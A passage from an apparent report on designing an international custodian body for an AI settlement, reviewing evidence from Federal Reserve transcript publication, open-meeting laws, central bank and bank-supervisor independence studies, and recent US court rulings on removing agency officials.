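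Under the agency's statute, a member loses its vote once its arrears equal its contributions for the previous two years. This penalty protects the budget least against the largest payers. The United States is assessed about a quarter of the regular budget, and a member with that share could withhold half of one year's budget before losing its vote. A state with a share of 0.1 percent would lose its vote after withholding 0.2 percent of a year's budget, which the inspectors would barely notice.

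A reserve fund could cover the shortfall. A body in this position would need half a year's spending in reserve to survive two years without its largest contributor. The founders of an AI custodian could collect that money when the agreement starts, before any member has a quarrel with the inspectors.

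## Natural experiments on publishing deliberations

The best evidence on how officials respond when a guardian body publishes its deliberations comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates. In 1993 its members learned that there was a nearly complete record of meetings they had believed were private.

The committee has 19 seats. Seven are for the Federal Reserve's governors in Washington, whom the US president appoints. The other twelve are for the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks, whom those banks' boards choose with the governors' approval. All 19 join the discussion, but only twelve vote: the governors, the president of the New York Reserve Bank and four other regional presidents in rotation.

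### The transcripts of October 1993

Fed staff had taped the meetings since the mid-1970s to help them write the minutes. Committee members believed that only the minutes survived. Staff did record over the tapes, but they first typed up almost every word and kept a copy. According to Hansen and colleagues, a few members found out about these transcripts earlier in 1993, and most of the rest learned of them around a conference call on 15 October. Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about leaks from the Fed, was then pressing the committee to be more open.

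Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Under pressure, the Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts after five years. In February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings, though members could already guess in November 1993 that it would. Researchers can therefore read what the same people said before and after they began to expect outsiders to see their words.

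*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) used the transcripts to record when members disagreed with Greenspan's proposals at 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. Members voiced less dissent after 1993. An earlier version (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) found the decline in opinions on both the current interest rate and the signal about future policy.

Spoken disagreement is a better measure than formal votes because members often argue against a decision and then vote for it. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) coded 5,570 recommendations from 1970 to 2008 and found that 22 percent differed from the final decision, while only 7 percent of formal votes were dissents.

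Comparing the years before and after 1993 can't separate the effect of publication from the effects of other changes. The economy grew steadily in the mid-1990s, which gave members less to disagree about, and the Clinton administration appointed more academic economists as governors. Iaryczower and colleagues adjusted for economic forecasts and members' backgrounds and still found that governors disagreed with the chair about 10 percentage points less often after 1993, from a starting rate of 29 percent. Regional presidents disagreed only 2 to 4 points less often.

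Less disagreement does not necessarily mean less reasoning. Woolley and Gardner (2017) searched the transcripts for terms that people use to introduce premises and conclusions. They found that publication had no independent effect on how often members used these terms. Members used them more in meetings where they disagreed more and spoke more equally. The measure is limited because a member can read out a well-reasoned script without listening to anyone.

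### Turning speech into measures

To find out what changed in the discussions, Hansen and colleagues had to analyse 3.9 million words. They used a topic model, a statistical method that treats each statement as a mixture of topics and each topic as a weighted list of words. Let θ₁ be the share of a statement that belongs to the first topic, and β₁ the chance that this topic produces a particular word. With 40 topics, the chance that any given word in the statement is that one is

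θ₁β₁ + θ₂β₂ + … + θ₄₀β₄₀

Suppose a statement is 70 percent about inflation and 30 percent about trade. If "price" makes up 5 percent of the words in the inflation topic and 1 percent in the trade topic, it should make up about 3.8 percent of the statement. An algorithm found the word lists and topic mixtures that best fitted the transcripts. The researchers then read the lists to see what each topic was about, rather than choosing the topics in advance.

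Many topics had little to do with policy. One covered the reports on regional business conditions that every Reserve Bank president gives by custom. Hansen and colleagues therefore kept the topics that best predicted whether a member would disagree with Greenspan. They identified disagreements from a record of voiced opinions that Ellen Meade had compiled by hand.

They measured how narrow each member's remarks were by squaring the share of each remaining topic and adding up the squares. A speech divided equally between two topics scores 0.5, and one divided equally among ten scores 0.1. They also measured how closely each member's topics matched the committee's average, and how likely a speaker with that mix of topics was to agree with the chair. As simpler measures, they counted words, statements, questions and numbers.

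The researchers analysed each meeting's two main discussions separately. In the first, members gave views on the economy that they had prepared over several weeks. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded. Better preparation should therefore appear mainly in the first discussion, and reluctance to disagree mainly in the second.

After 1993, the average member spoke 30 percent more words in the policy discussion but made 16 percent fewer separate statements. Members also asked 29 percent fewer questions and quoted 45 percent more numbers. The discussion had apparently become a series of prepared speeches. Some of the change may not be real, because the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interruptions.

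### New members and experienced ones

Hansen and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings, since editing, economic news and fashions in economics affect both groups. Theory predicts that reputation will matter most to newer members, so if publication works through reputation, the gap between the two groups should change after October 1993.

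They followed the 19 people in office at the time of the change, from four years before it to four years after, and measured experience by years of work anywhere in the Federal Reserve. The table shows how a newcomer's behaviour changed relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before publication.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
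|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | +48% | +78% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Narrowness of topics | No clear change | +9% |
| Predicted agreement with the chair | Not measured | +3.5% |

In the discussion of the economy, newcomers also spent more time on data and raised topics less like their colleagues', which suggests they had done more research of their own. In the policy discussion, they spoke less often and covered fewer subjects. Publication seems to have made them better prepared but less willing to debate.

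Some of these results are more secure than others. Hansen and colleagues repeated the test with a false starting date of October 1990, when nothing had changed. Newcomers' extra use of numbers in the economic discussion was about as large in the false test as in the real one, although it was too imprecise to be statistically significant. That trend may therefore have begun before publication. The extra time on data and the extra numbers in the policy discussion are better evidence, because both estimates had the opposite sign in the false test.

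The evidence that newcomers became especially reluctant to dissent is weak. The effect is small, and it lost statistical significance when Hansen and colleagues used 70 topics instead of 40. Meade's hand-compiled record of dissent also showed no significant difference between newcomers and veterans. The drop in questions and separate statements is clearer, and it may matter more for a guardian body, because a committee that asks fewer questions can miss a danger even if nobody is hiding an opinion.

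### Whether the gain outweighs the loss

Hansen and colleagues measured whether other members later took up the topics a newcomer had raised, to compare the information a committee gains from better preparation with what it loses from reluctance to speak. The method resembles the one search engines use to rank web pages, in which a link from an important page counts for more. A newcomer scores higher if Greenspan returns to the same topics than if a member whom nobody follows does.

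After publication, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. Their influence on the committee within a meeting rose by about 2 to 7 percent, depending on how the researchers measured similarity, and their influence on Greenspan at the next meeting rose by about 2 to 12 percent. The placebo test for 1990 showed neither effect. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain in preparation mattered at least as much as the loss of open disagreement.

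Part of the gain in influence could come from conformity. If a newcomer sticks to the committee's usual topics, those topics will probably come up again at the next meeting, and the newcomer will look influential. Conformity is a weaker explanation for influence within a meeting, because newcomers' topics in the first discussion had become less like everyone else's. Greater influence also doesn't show that newcomers were right, and Hansen and colleagues do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

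Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate whether they did. In their model, a member recommends either higher or lower rates without knowing for certain which the economy needs. The member's loss is π from mistakenly recommending higher rates and 1 − π from mistakenly recommending lower ones. If the member believes higher rates are right with probability p, the expected loss is (1 − p)π from recommending higher rates and p(1 − π) from recommending lower ones. The member therefore does better to recommend higher rates when p is greater than π. A member with π = 0.7 leans toward lower rates and needs to be more than 70 percent sure before recommending higher ones.

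Members in the model also want outsiders to think they are experts. An expert would judge the economy correctly regardless of their leanings, so members hide those leanings when others can see their recommendations. The model therefore implies that publication raised the overall chance of a correct recommendation, increasing it when the economy needed lower rates but reducing it when the economy needed higher ones.

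That result is awkward for a body that guards against inflation, since failing to raise rates in a boom is the error it exists to avoid. There is an overall gain because the data contain more periods when lower rates were the right policy, and the calculation treats both errors as equally bad. The gain also depends on the model's estimate of the right policy for each meeting, which nobody can observe directly.

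Publication also made regional presidents more responsive to conditions in their districts. Before 1993, local unemployment had no clear effect on how they differed from the chair. Afterwards, as local unemployment rose from 3 points below the national rate to just over 3 points above it, the median president went from recommending an interest rate 0.14 points above the chair's to one 0.14 points below. Reserve Bank presidents are partly meant to report on their districts, but they are supposed to vote in the interest of the whole country. Publication may have given local audiences more influence over them.

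### Governors who stopped dissenting

Formal dissents fell most among the governors. Calomiris and Mamaysky (2020), in *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy*, report that governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, only four of them after 1993. Their rate fell from about 5.5 dissents a year to one every five years, while the regional presidents' rate fell only from about 4.6 a year to 3.6.

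Calomiris and Mamaysky argue that governors now settle their differences outside the meeting. They cite Cannon (2015), who compared the tone of members' remarks with the state of the economy. Before 1993, governors sounded more positive when the economy was doing well. Afterwards that relationship reversed, while the presidents' remarks still helped predict the economy. Governors may therefore have become less candid.

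But publishing transcripts is only an indirect explanation for the missing votes, because the Fed already disclosed who had voted against a decision. Greenspan's growing authority may also explain them. Laurence Meyer, a former governor quoted by Hansen and colleagues, recalled that the chair visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. The regional presidents worked in other cities, and there is no sign that he did the same with them. That could explain why only the governors fell silent.

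A calmer economy explains less. Thornton and Wheelock (*Making sense of dissents*, 2014) found that dissents surged in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when inflation and unemployment were both unusually high, but found no correlation between dissents and either measure at other times. A calmer economy would also have affected presidents and governors alike.

Dissent has since returned. Morningstar's *Just how divided is the Fed?* counts one dissent in September 2025, two in October and three in December. In October and December, Governor Stephen Miran wanted a larger cut while one or more regional presidents wanted none. Four members dissented in April 2026, the most since October 1992, according to Axios' *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades* (2026). In October 2026, Governor Lisa Cook and Cleveland Fed President Beth Hammack dissented in favour of a rate rise. Gioino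 (2026), in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented together*, notes that this was Cook's first dissent in four years on the board.

The Fed was publishing transcripts after five years both when governors had stopped dissenting and when they started again, so that policy cannot fully explain how often they dissent. A count of dissents also does not show whether a committee is resisting political interference. Miran dissented in favor of the lower rates that President Trump was demanding, while Cook, whom Trump had tried to dismiss, dissented in favor of higher ones, yet each adds one dissent to the count.

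The count also leaves out members who object without casting a dissenting vote. After the December 2025 meeting, Bloomberg's *‘Silent Dissents’ Reveal Growing Fed Resistance to Powell’s Cuts* (2025) reported that many regional presidents without a vote that year had signalled opposition to the cut. KPMG's *Warsh's short-lived honeymoon* (2026) describes governors as more cautious about dissenting in public, and suggests that the three presidents who dissented in July 2026 were partly expressing views that some governors shared.

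### Open meetings by law

The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 goes further than delayed transcripts by letting the public attend meetings. It applies to federal agencies led by a board or commission, most of whose members are appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. These agencies must normally announce a meeting a week in advance and let anyone watch. They can vote to close a meeting for one of ten reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or national defence, but must usually keep a recording or transcript of it.

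The act covers discussions of official business among enough members to take a decision. On a five-member commission with a quorum of three, two members can discuss a case in private but three cannot. On a three-member commission, two members are a quorum, so no two can discuss a case in private. The chair of a five-member commission can still build a majority by speaking to two colleagues separately, because neither conversation counts as a meeting.

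Commissions seem to have used such alternatives. In 1984 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, concluded that the act had weakened group decision-making. Commissioners relied more on staff to carry messages between them, on written votes and on private one-on-one talks. This evidence comes largely from officials' own accounts, and there was no similar group of commissions outside the act for comparison. It is therefore stronger evidence of how commissions adapted than of whether their decisions became worse.

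Moving a guardian body's discussions to staff offices can defeat the purpose of openness, because a member can give way to a company in private and then read a respectable statement in public. The Fed's rate-setting committee meets behind closed doors and is not bound by the act, but it follows most of the act's rules. Hansen and colleagues take this as a sign that the committee had its substantive discussions in formal meetings, although they cannot rule out conversations between pairs of members.

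### Voting in turn or all at once

Openness within a committee can also distort its decisions, because members who vote later know how earlier ones voted. The FDA, the American drug regulator, asks panels of outside experts for advice on new drugs at public meetings. Panel members used to vote aloud, one after another. In 2007 the FDA began having them vote simultaneously and then state their votes and reasons for the record.

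Voting in turn can make a panel less accurate, as a simple model shows. Suppose a drug has an even chance of being safe, and each of eleven experts judges it correctly 70 percent of the time. If the first two vote for approval, a third with doubts may reason that two opinions outweigh one and also vote for approval. Everyone after that can reason the same way, so an eleven-to-nothing vote may reflect only two experts' judgement. Under these assumptions, a panel voting in turn is wrong about 16 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent if all eleven vote independently and the majority decides.

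Under Greenspan, members of the Fed's rate-setting committee, the FOMC, voted in alphabetical order. *Is There a Limit on FOMC Dissents?* reports that a member's decision to dissent depended partly on that order and on how many colleagues had already dissented. A surname has no bearing on the right interest rate, so this is fairly good evidence that earlier votes influenced later ones. Simultaneous voting removes that influence with almost no downside, and everyone can still see how each member voted.

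In laboratory committees, researchers can vary openness directly. Fehrler and Hughes gave participants private information of varying quality, let them confer and then had them vote. Depending on the treatment, observers saw only the group's decision, the decision and the individual votes, or the decision, the votes and the discussion. With more openness, members pooled their information less well in both discussion and voting, although they shared more than the theory had predicted.

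Hansen and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence of conformity. It tests the harm from openness more directly than the Fed's transcripts can, because the experimenters knew the right answer and what each member had seen. But participants received their information from the experimenters and had no research to do beforehand, so the experiment could not measure better preparation, which was the main benefit of openness at the Fed.

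### What to publish and when

A guardian body has several ways to be open, and they differ in what they allow outsiders to check.

| What the body publishes | What it helps outsiders check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Votes by name | Whether a member consistently favours one side | Governments or employers punish members for their votes |
| Written reasons | Whether the decision fits the body's legal task | An agreed text hides doubts |
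| Minutes without names | Whether members discussed a known danger | Whoever writes them can soften a dispute |
| Transcripts after some years | Who argued for what, and how well | Members ask fewer questions and read from scripts |
| Live meetings | Whether the official record is accurate | The real discussion moves elsewhere |

In 2014 the Bank of England commissioned a review from Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, after a member of parliament asked why it did not publish transcripts of its rate-setting meetings as the Fed did. The Independent reported that the Bank had been recording the meetings and destroying the recordings soon afterwards. Following Warsh's review, *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* (2014), the Bank decided to publish transcripts of only part of each meeting, with an eight-year delay.

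Members of the Bank's committee spent the first day in open debate and the second reading prepared statements. The Bank publishes only the second day. Hansen and colleagues approve of this division because their evidence suggests that publication improves prepared remarks and inhibits spontaneous ones. The Bank also decided to release its minutes on the day of the decision instead of two weeks later.

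The arrangement protects debate but is less useful against capture or political interference. If a minister had persuaded a member to change sides, any evidence of it would most likely be in the first day's discussion. A guardian body could seal the record of that discussion and let a court or an inspector general read it during an investigation. Members would then know that someone might read the record, but they would not have to perform for the public.

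Warsh now chairs the Federal Reserve and is changing how it communicates. *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that at his first meeting, in June 2026, the committee cut its statement on interest rates from 341 words to 132. In October he announced fewer meetings to set rates and new ones where members will discuss strategy without making decisions, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026). Separating debate from decisions could encourage members to think aloud, but the effect will depend largely on whether the Fed publishes transcripts of the strategy meetings.

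The length of the delay determines whether members are still in office when the public reads their words. If a member serves seven years under a five-year delay, transcripts from the first two years will appear before the member leaves. Under an eight-year delay, no transcripts from the member's term will appear by then. The longer delay lets members speak more freely, but nobody can use the transcripts to decide whether to reappoint them. A body that wants both frank discussion and evidence for reappointment decisions could publish votes and reasons immediately and the discussion later.

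Publishing votes by name would be especially risky for the custodian of an AI settlement. Its members would probably come from the countries that signed, and each government could see at once whether its own national had supported it. The Reserve Bank presidents' response to local unemployment suggests that this scrutiny would affect how members vote. The custodian could immediately publish the vote count and the arguments on both sides, but withhold the names until the members concerned have left office. Governments might still learn the names through leaks, so members would also need the protection of long, non-renewable terms.

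## Comparisons across countries: fixed terms and protection from removal

Researchers have compared countries to study the effects of protecting officials from dismissal, because governments do not grant this protection at random and other things usually change when a single body gains or loses it. Most have studied central banks, because almost every country has one and publishes regular inflation figures.

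### Scoring the law and the practice

The economist Davide Romelli built an index of legal independence by coding the central bank laws of 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. It covers 42 features of the law and runs from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence). Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, list the scoring rules, including these on terms and removal:

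| Feature of the law | Scores |
|---|---|
| Governor's term | Over 8 years: 1. Six to 8 years: 0.75. Five years: 0.5. Four years: 0.25. Shorter, or no fixed term: 0 |
| Reappointment of the governor | Never: 1. Two consecutive terms at most: 0.5. Allowed: 0 |
| Dismissal of the governor | Law does not mention it: 1. Only for reasons unrelated to policy: 0.83. Whenever the legislature wishes: 0.33. Whenever the government wishes: 0 |
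| Staggered terms for the board | Required: 1. Not required: 0 |

Laws that do not mention dismissal get the top score for protection from it. In the United States, however, courts generally let the president dismiss officials whom Congress has not expressly protected.

Protection from removal is also a very small part of the index. The index has six equally weighted parts, and the part on the governor and board contains 14 questions. If those questions also count equally, the rule on dismissing the governor makes up one eighty-fourth of the index. If a country whose government could dismiss the governor at will began allowing dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy, its score would rise by about 0.01. Studies that use the whole index therefore test protection from removal together with other reforms, including limits on lending to the government and a clear goal of stable prices.

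Researchers have usually measured actual independence by counting how often the central bank governor changes. If the law sets five-year terms but a country has had five governors in ten years, some of them probably left under pressure. In *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, a 2025 European Central Bank working paper, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque averaged these changes over five-year periods.

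Turnover is a crude measure because governors also retire, fall ill or take other jobs. Interference may also not show up in turnover at all, since a governor who does what the government wants may stay for decades. Ennser-Jedenastik (2014), cited in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell 2026), found that governors who belonged to the ruling party stayed in office longer than others.

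### The slow effect of stronger laws

Athanasopoulos and colleagues estimated how inflation changes after a country strengthens its central bank law. In their model, inflation this year depends on the previous year's legal independence and on inflation in the four years before. A reform lowers inflation directly, and lower inflation this year then helps to lower it next year. If β is the direct effect and γ is the share of past inflation that carries over, the effect eventually adds up to

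β / (1 − γ)

For the 134 countries in the main analysis, β was about −4.7 and γ about 0.64, so the long-run effect of moving from 0 to 1 on the index was about −12.9. Of that effect, 36 percent appears in the first year and about 96 percent within ten years. These figures use a compressed scale to keep a few hyperinflations from dominating the results.

The estimates, converted back to ordinary inflation, imply that raising a country's score from 0.25 to 0.75 lowers annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and 10.2 points in developing ones. That is a very large reform, since the average score across countries rose by only 0.2 between the 1970s and 2018–2023, from 0.49 to 0.69. The same estimates imply that an increase of 0.2 would lower inflation by about 1.5 points in an advanced economy and 4 points in a developing one.

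The delay comes partly from the model's assumption that effects spread through past inflation at a steady rate. But when Athanasopoulos and colleagues dropped that assumption and estimated the effect separately for each of the ten years after a change in the law, the effect still grew over time. One would expect this if people wait to see whether a government respects a new law before they believe it.

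It is harder to show that the laws caused the fall in inflation, because a government that has decided to reduce inflation may strengthen its central bank and cut its own spending in the same year. Athanasopoulos and colleagues therefore used only the part of legal independence that they could predict from the country's earlier laws, its neighbours' laws and whether it had recently had a loan programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They still found the effect. But IMF programmes usually require spending cuts, which can lower inflation on their own, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

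Jung and colleagues used the same index to study a precursor to inflation. They measured how much faster a country's money supply grew than its real output, a gap that averaged 11.7 percent a year in their data. They compared countries that had passed a reform of above-average size with countries that had not. They found no statistically significant difference in the first nine years. After ten to fourteen years, the gap was 2 to 3 points smaller in the reforming countries, and most of that reduction remained after fifteen to nineteen years.

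They also report that a one-percentage-point rise in the index reduces excess money growth by 21 percent after ten years. Those units are hard to take literally, because the 20-point rise in the average score since the 1970s would imply a reduction of 420 percent. The estimates for larger reforms are easier to interpret and more believable.

Other results in the paper limit its lessons for designing guardian bodies. The effect came mainly from reforms before 2001, and it was not significant in autocracies, where a leader can more easily ignore the law. When Jung and colleagues tested the six parts of the index separately, the most important were control over policy, clear objectives and limits on lending to the government. The part that covers terms, appointments and dismissal was not among them. In a shorter account of the study, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque say that financial independence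 also matters over longer periods.

A ten-year delay is a problem for any body that politicians can reform more often than once a decade. A government that weakened a strong central bank law today might see little harm before the next election, or even the one after. But nobody has shown that weakening a law does as much harm as strengthening it does good. Only 15 countries in the European Central Bank study had made a large reversal, and the harm Jung and colleagues estimated from those reversals was not statistically significant.

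### When politicians replace the governor

Bolhuis and colleagues looked at what governments did rather than what their laws allowed. They examined all 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024 and judged whether each was political.

The three economists first set aside changes of governor that followed clear rules and for which news reports mentioned no displeasure with the old governor or political favour toward the new one. Each then separately read the news about every remaining case. They did not count departures over personal scandals, such as that of the Swiss governor who resigned in 2012 after his wife's currency trading came to light. They counted Raghuram Rajan's departure from the Reserve Bank of India in 2016 because, although his term had ended, his recent predecessors had all received an extension and he left after weeks of public attacks.

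Fifty of the 132 changes were political by this method: 45 of 93 in emerging markets and 5 of 39 in advanced economies. They were concentrated in a few countries. At least three-quarters of the changes were political in four countries, while eleven countries had no political changes. Governors who left in a political change had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the rest. The governors who replaced them in political changes were less likely to have come up through the central bank and far more likely to belong to a political party.

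Bolhuis and colleagues then compared official inflation targets with the inflation that professional forecasters expected five years ahead. In countries with no political changes of governor, forecasters expected inflation close to the target. They expected it to exceed the target by about 1 percentage point where most changes were political, and by more than 2 points where nearly all were. Scores on Romelli's legal index showed no such pattern and were almost unrelated to how often a country's governors changed for political reasons.

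This comparison does not show that political changes cause the mistrust, because high inflation gives a government a reason to replace the governor, and the countries with the worst results are few and unstable in other ways. Bolhuis and colleagues therefore tracked countries month by month after each change was announced and compared them with countries that had no change at the time. They left out countries at war, on IMF support or with a fixed exchange rate. After a political change, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster for a while. There was no notable shift after routine changes. The size of these effects is very uncertain, but the pattern is what theory predicts when a government wants growth now and accepts higher inflation later.

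The effect on inflation expectations depended largely on the new governor's views. Bolhuis and colleagues called governors orthodox if they kept to conventional tools and a strict separation from government finance. After a political change that brought in an unorthodox governor, forecasters raised their five-year inflation expectations by about 1 percentage point more than in similar countries. Expectations barely moved when the new governor was orthodox, even though the appointment was just as political.

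This result may be circular. The researchers used a language model to find press articles on each governor's views, and the articles covered the governor's whole term, so a governor who let inflation rise may have been seen as unorthodox for that reason. The sample also contains only 18 political appointments of unorthodox governors. Even so, the result suggests that a government does most harm when it fills a vacancy with someone who does not share the institution's purpose. In a guardian body, such an appointment could quickly cause mission drift.

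### Why turnover studies disagree

Jung and colleagues found no relationship between governor turnover and money growth, even when they counted only governors who left before their terms ended. The study of political changes counted a different set of governors, which may explain why the two findings seem to conflict. An early departure may be a retirement, and Rajan's departure was political even though he served his full term.

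Earlier work by Vuletin and Zhu (2011) supports this explanation. According to Bolhuis and colleagues, Vuletin and Zhu separated governors whom governments removed early or replaced with allies from those who left routinely at the end of a term, and found that inflation rose only after the political replacements. Counting all departures together hides this effect because many of them are harmless.

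Governments can also influence a central bank without replacing anyone. Carola Binder (2021) searched market intelligence reports for signs of political pressure on 118 central banks in the 2010s. According to Jung and colleagues, she found that about 10 percent of them faced pressure in an average year, including banks with strong legal independence. Bolhuis and colleagues add that increases in pressure were associated with higher and more persistent inflation. In the United States, Drechsel (2024) studied presidents' personal contacts with the head of the Federal Reserve, especially Richard Nixon's pressure on Arthur Burns. Athanasopoulos and colleagues quote Drechsel's conclusion that such contact can "strongly and persistently raise inflation". Nixon never dismissed Burns, so a measure based on dismissals would have missed the episode.

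### What written protection is worth

Political changes of governor are about as common under strong laws as under weak ones, but this doesn't show that written protections have no effect. The comparison covers 28 economies after 2000, when most of them had already strengthened their laws. The studies that find an effect cover far more countries over fifty years and follow each one before and after its reforms. Countries with a history of interference may also write the strictest laws, sometimes because a lender insists. A strict law could then reduce interference in such a country and still leave it with more than a neighbour that has a weak law but little history of interference.

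Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) described a "seesaw effect", in which a government that loses one means of control makes more use of another. Ioannidou and colleagues (2022), whom Bolhuis and colleagues cite, found signs of this in central banking, where political appointments of governors became more common as countries gave their central banks more freedom to operate. A rule against dismissal does not stop a government from waiting for a vacancy and filling it with an ally.

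Fixed terms therefore need a selection rule. Even with ten-year terms and full protection from dismissal, the custodian of an AI settlement could drift from its mission if each party filled vacant seats with loyal officials. To reduce this risk, its founders could bar anyone who had held political office in the past few years and let a panel of technical experts from several countries draw up a shortlist. Laws score higher on Romelli's index if they include rules of this kind, such as required qualifications, but nobody has yet measured the effect of these rules separately from the rest of the law.

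### Bank supervisors

Inflation is an unusually visible harm, so results for central banks may not carry over to safety regulators. Bank supervisors are a closer match because they guard against rare crises and must often refuse something that a firm wants. Nicolò Fraccaroli, whose study of shared supervision found fewer bad loans in corrupt countries that used it, has also studied supervisors' independence. Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020), in *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?*, scored the laws of 43 countries from 1999 to 2019 on three aspects:

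- **Appointment:** who appoints and removes the head of the agency, and how long the term lasts
- **Rule-making:** whether the supervisor needs the government's approval to issue binding rules
- **Budget:** whether the government must approve the agency's spending

Fraccaroli and colleagues looked at what happened after a country changed its law to give its supervisor more independence. They did not compare raw scores across countries, because law and practice can differ widely. Germany's supervisor scores low because the finance ministry oversees it and approves its budget, but IMF assessors found no evidence that the ministry had influenced its decisions. Turkey's supervisor has strong legal independence, yet the assessors saw several channels through which the government could influence it.

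In the year after such a reform, the share of loans that borrowers weren't repaying was about 2.8 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. The result held for large and small banks, and when American banks were excluded from the sample. Banks' profits also became less volatile, and their costs fell relative to their income.

An improvement of that size within a year is suspiciously fast, given that central bank reforms take about a decade to have their full effect. The change in lending is also suspiciously large. Fraccaroli and colleagues report that lending fell by 0.18 percent after a reform, but they measured growth as a difference in logarithms, so their coefficient of −0.177 means that loans ended the year about 16 percent lower than they otherwise would have. A new appointment rule could hardly do that alone. Reforms were most frequent in 2003 and 2011, and the researchers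 think the later wave was probably a reaction to the financial crisis. Banks that clean up after a crisis write off bad loans, which reduces both total lending and the share of loans that are bad. Some of the apparent benefit of independence may therefore come from banks' recovery after the crisis.

The study also has fewer independent tests than observations. The main estimate uses about 35,000 yearly observations of banks, but the countries passed only about 56 reforms in total, and every bank in a country experienced the same reform.

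A later version, Sowerbutts's *Regulatory independence and financial stability*, covers 98 countries and reports a much smaller figure, a 0.4-point fall in the share of bad loans for each one-unit rise in the index. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one measures the effect of passing any reform and the later one measures the effect of a given change in score. If the index runs from 0 to 1, like the central bank indices its designers used as a model, 0.4 points would be the gain from moving from no independence to complete independence.

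The larger sample strengthens the case that the supervisor's own independence matters. When Sowerbutts and her co-authors replaced their index with one for central bank independence, the relationship disappeared. This makes it less likely that supervisory independence is just a sign of a well-governed country, since such a country would tend to score well on both indices. The share of bad loans also rose less during banking crises where supervisors were more independent, although that finding was less robust.

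None of these figures separates the effects of appointment, rule-making and budget, and neither do the results that Sowerbutts reports. Fraccaroli and colleagues left that question to later research. So even the best evidence on a regulator outside monetary policy cannot show whether protecting its head from dismissal does any good without the other two. There appears to be no comparable study of nuclear or drug regulators, whose failures are too rare or too hard to count.

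### The American rulings on removal

In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid the president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its members, Rebecca Slaughter, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. She sued, and the Court sided with the president by six votes to three. The *Slaughter* ruling ended the protection that most American commissions had under the 1935 decision.

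*Trump v. Cook*, the ruling that spared the Federal Reserve, arose after Trump tried in August 2025 to dismiss Lisa Cook over statements in mortgage documents from before she joined the board. She denied wrongdoing, and the ruling let her keep her seat for now.

Supporters of the *Slaughter* ruling argue that it makes commissions accountable to voters. The Constitution gives executive power to a president whom voters can remove. If a commission enforces the law badly and the president cannot dismiss its members, voters have nobody to punish. The argument is especially strong when a commissioner has grown too timid or too close to an industry, because protection from removal can keep that commissioner in office for years.

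Opponents reply that Congress is elected too, and that it created these protections in laws that presidents signed. Protected members were never free of oversight, because commissions answer to the courts for their decisions and to Congress for their budgets. For a guardian body, the central objection is that an official whom the president can dismiss over a single decision will think about the president when making it.

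The evidence supports the exception for the Federal Reserve better than the theory does. Central banks are the only guardian bodies for which researchers have linked independence to better results across many countries and decades. But the theoretical reason for protecting them, that politicians give too little weight to future harm, applies at least as well to nuclear regulators. In a May 2025 order, the court instead justified the exception on historical grounds, calling the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with roots in the first national banks. That reasoning gives no basis for protecting a nuclear regulator created in 1974.

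### The effects so far

Five months is too short to see how the *Slaughter* ruling has affected public safety. The consumer finance bureau's director lost protection from removal in 2020, but the bureau's funding crisis came only in 2025, after a change of president. This suggests that losing protection may have little effect until a government wants to use its new power.

In June 2025 the president dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Hanson said that the president had given no cause, although the commission's statute required one. The White House responded that organisations work better when their leaders share the same aims. The statutory protection had therefore failed at the NRC a year before the court struck down the equivalent rule for the Federal Trade Commission.

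The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's protection from presidential control had never been very strong. Its five members serve staggered five-year terms, one of which ends each June, so a president can normally fill four of the five seats in a single term without dismissing anyone. The power of removal lets a president replace members faster and puts pressure on those who remain. A commissioner who votes against a reactor licence now risks being dismissed that week, whereas before the risk was not being reappointed.

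There is no clear sign yet that this threat has changed a safety decision. An executive order began the overhaul of the commission's rules in May 2025, before Hanson's dismissal and the ruling, so neither can have started it. The commission is also issuing licences faster because Congress and the president have both asked for speed, and a quick approval may be a good one.

Without waiting for an accident, researchers could test whether fear of dismissal affects how NRC commissioners vote. The agency's technical staff make written recommendations, and commissioners vote on many of them by name. If the fear matters, commissioners should start overruling staff more often in the direction the president favours, and the change should be greatest among members with years left in their terms, because they have the most to lose. Members in their last few months would be a comparison group, provided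 they were not hoping for reappointment.

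## Performance records of inspectors general

A commissioner who gives in to a president or a company may leave no sign of it in the public record. An inspector general works inside the commissioner's agency and is more likely than an outsider to find out. American inspectors general have for decades published figures on how much waste and fraud they find, but these figures show very little about whether the agencies still pursue their missions.

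### How the 1978 act works

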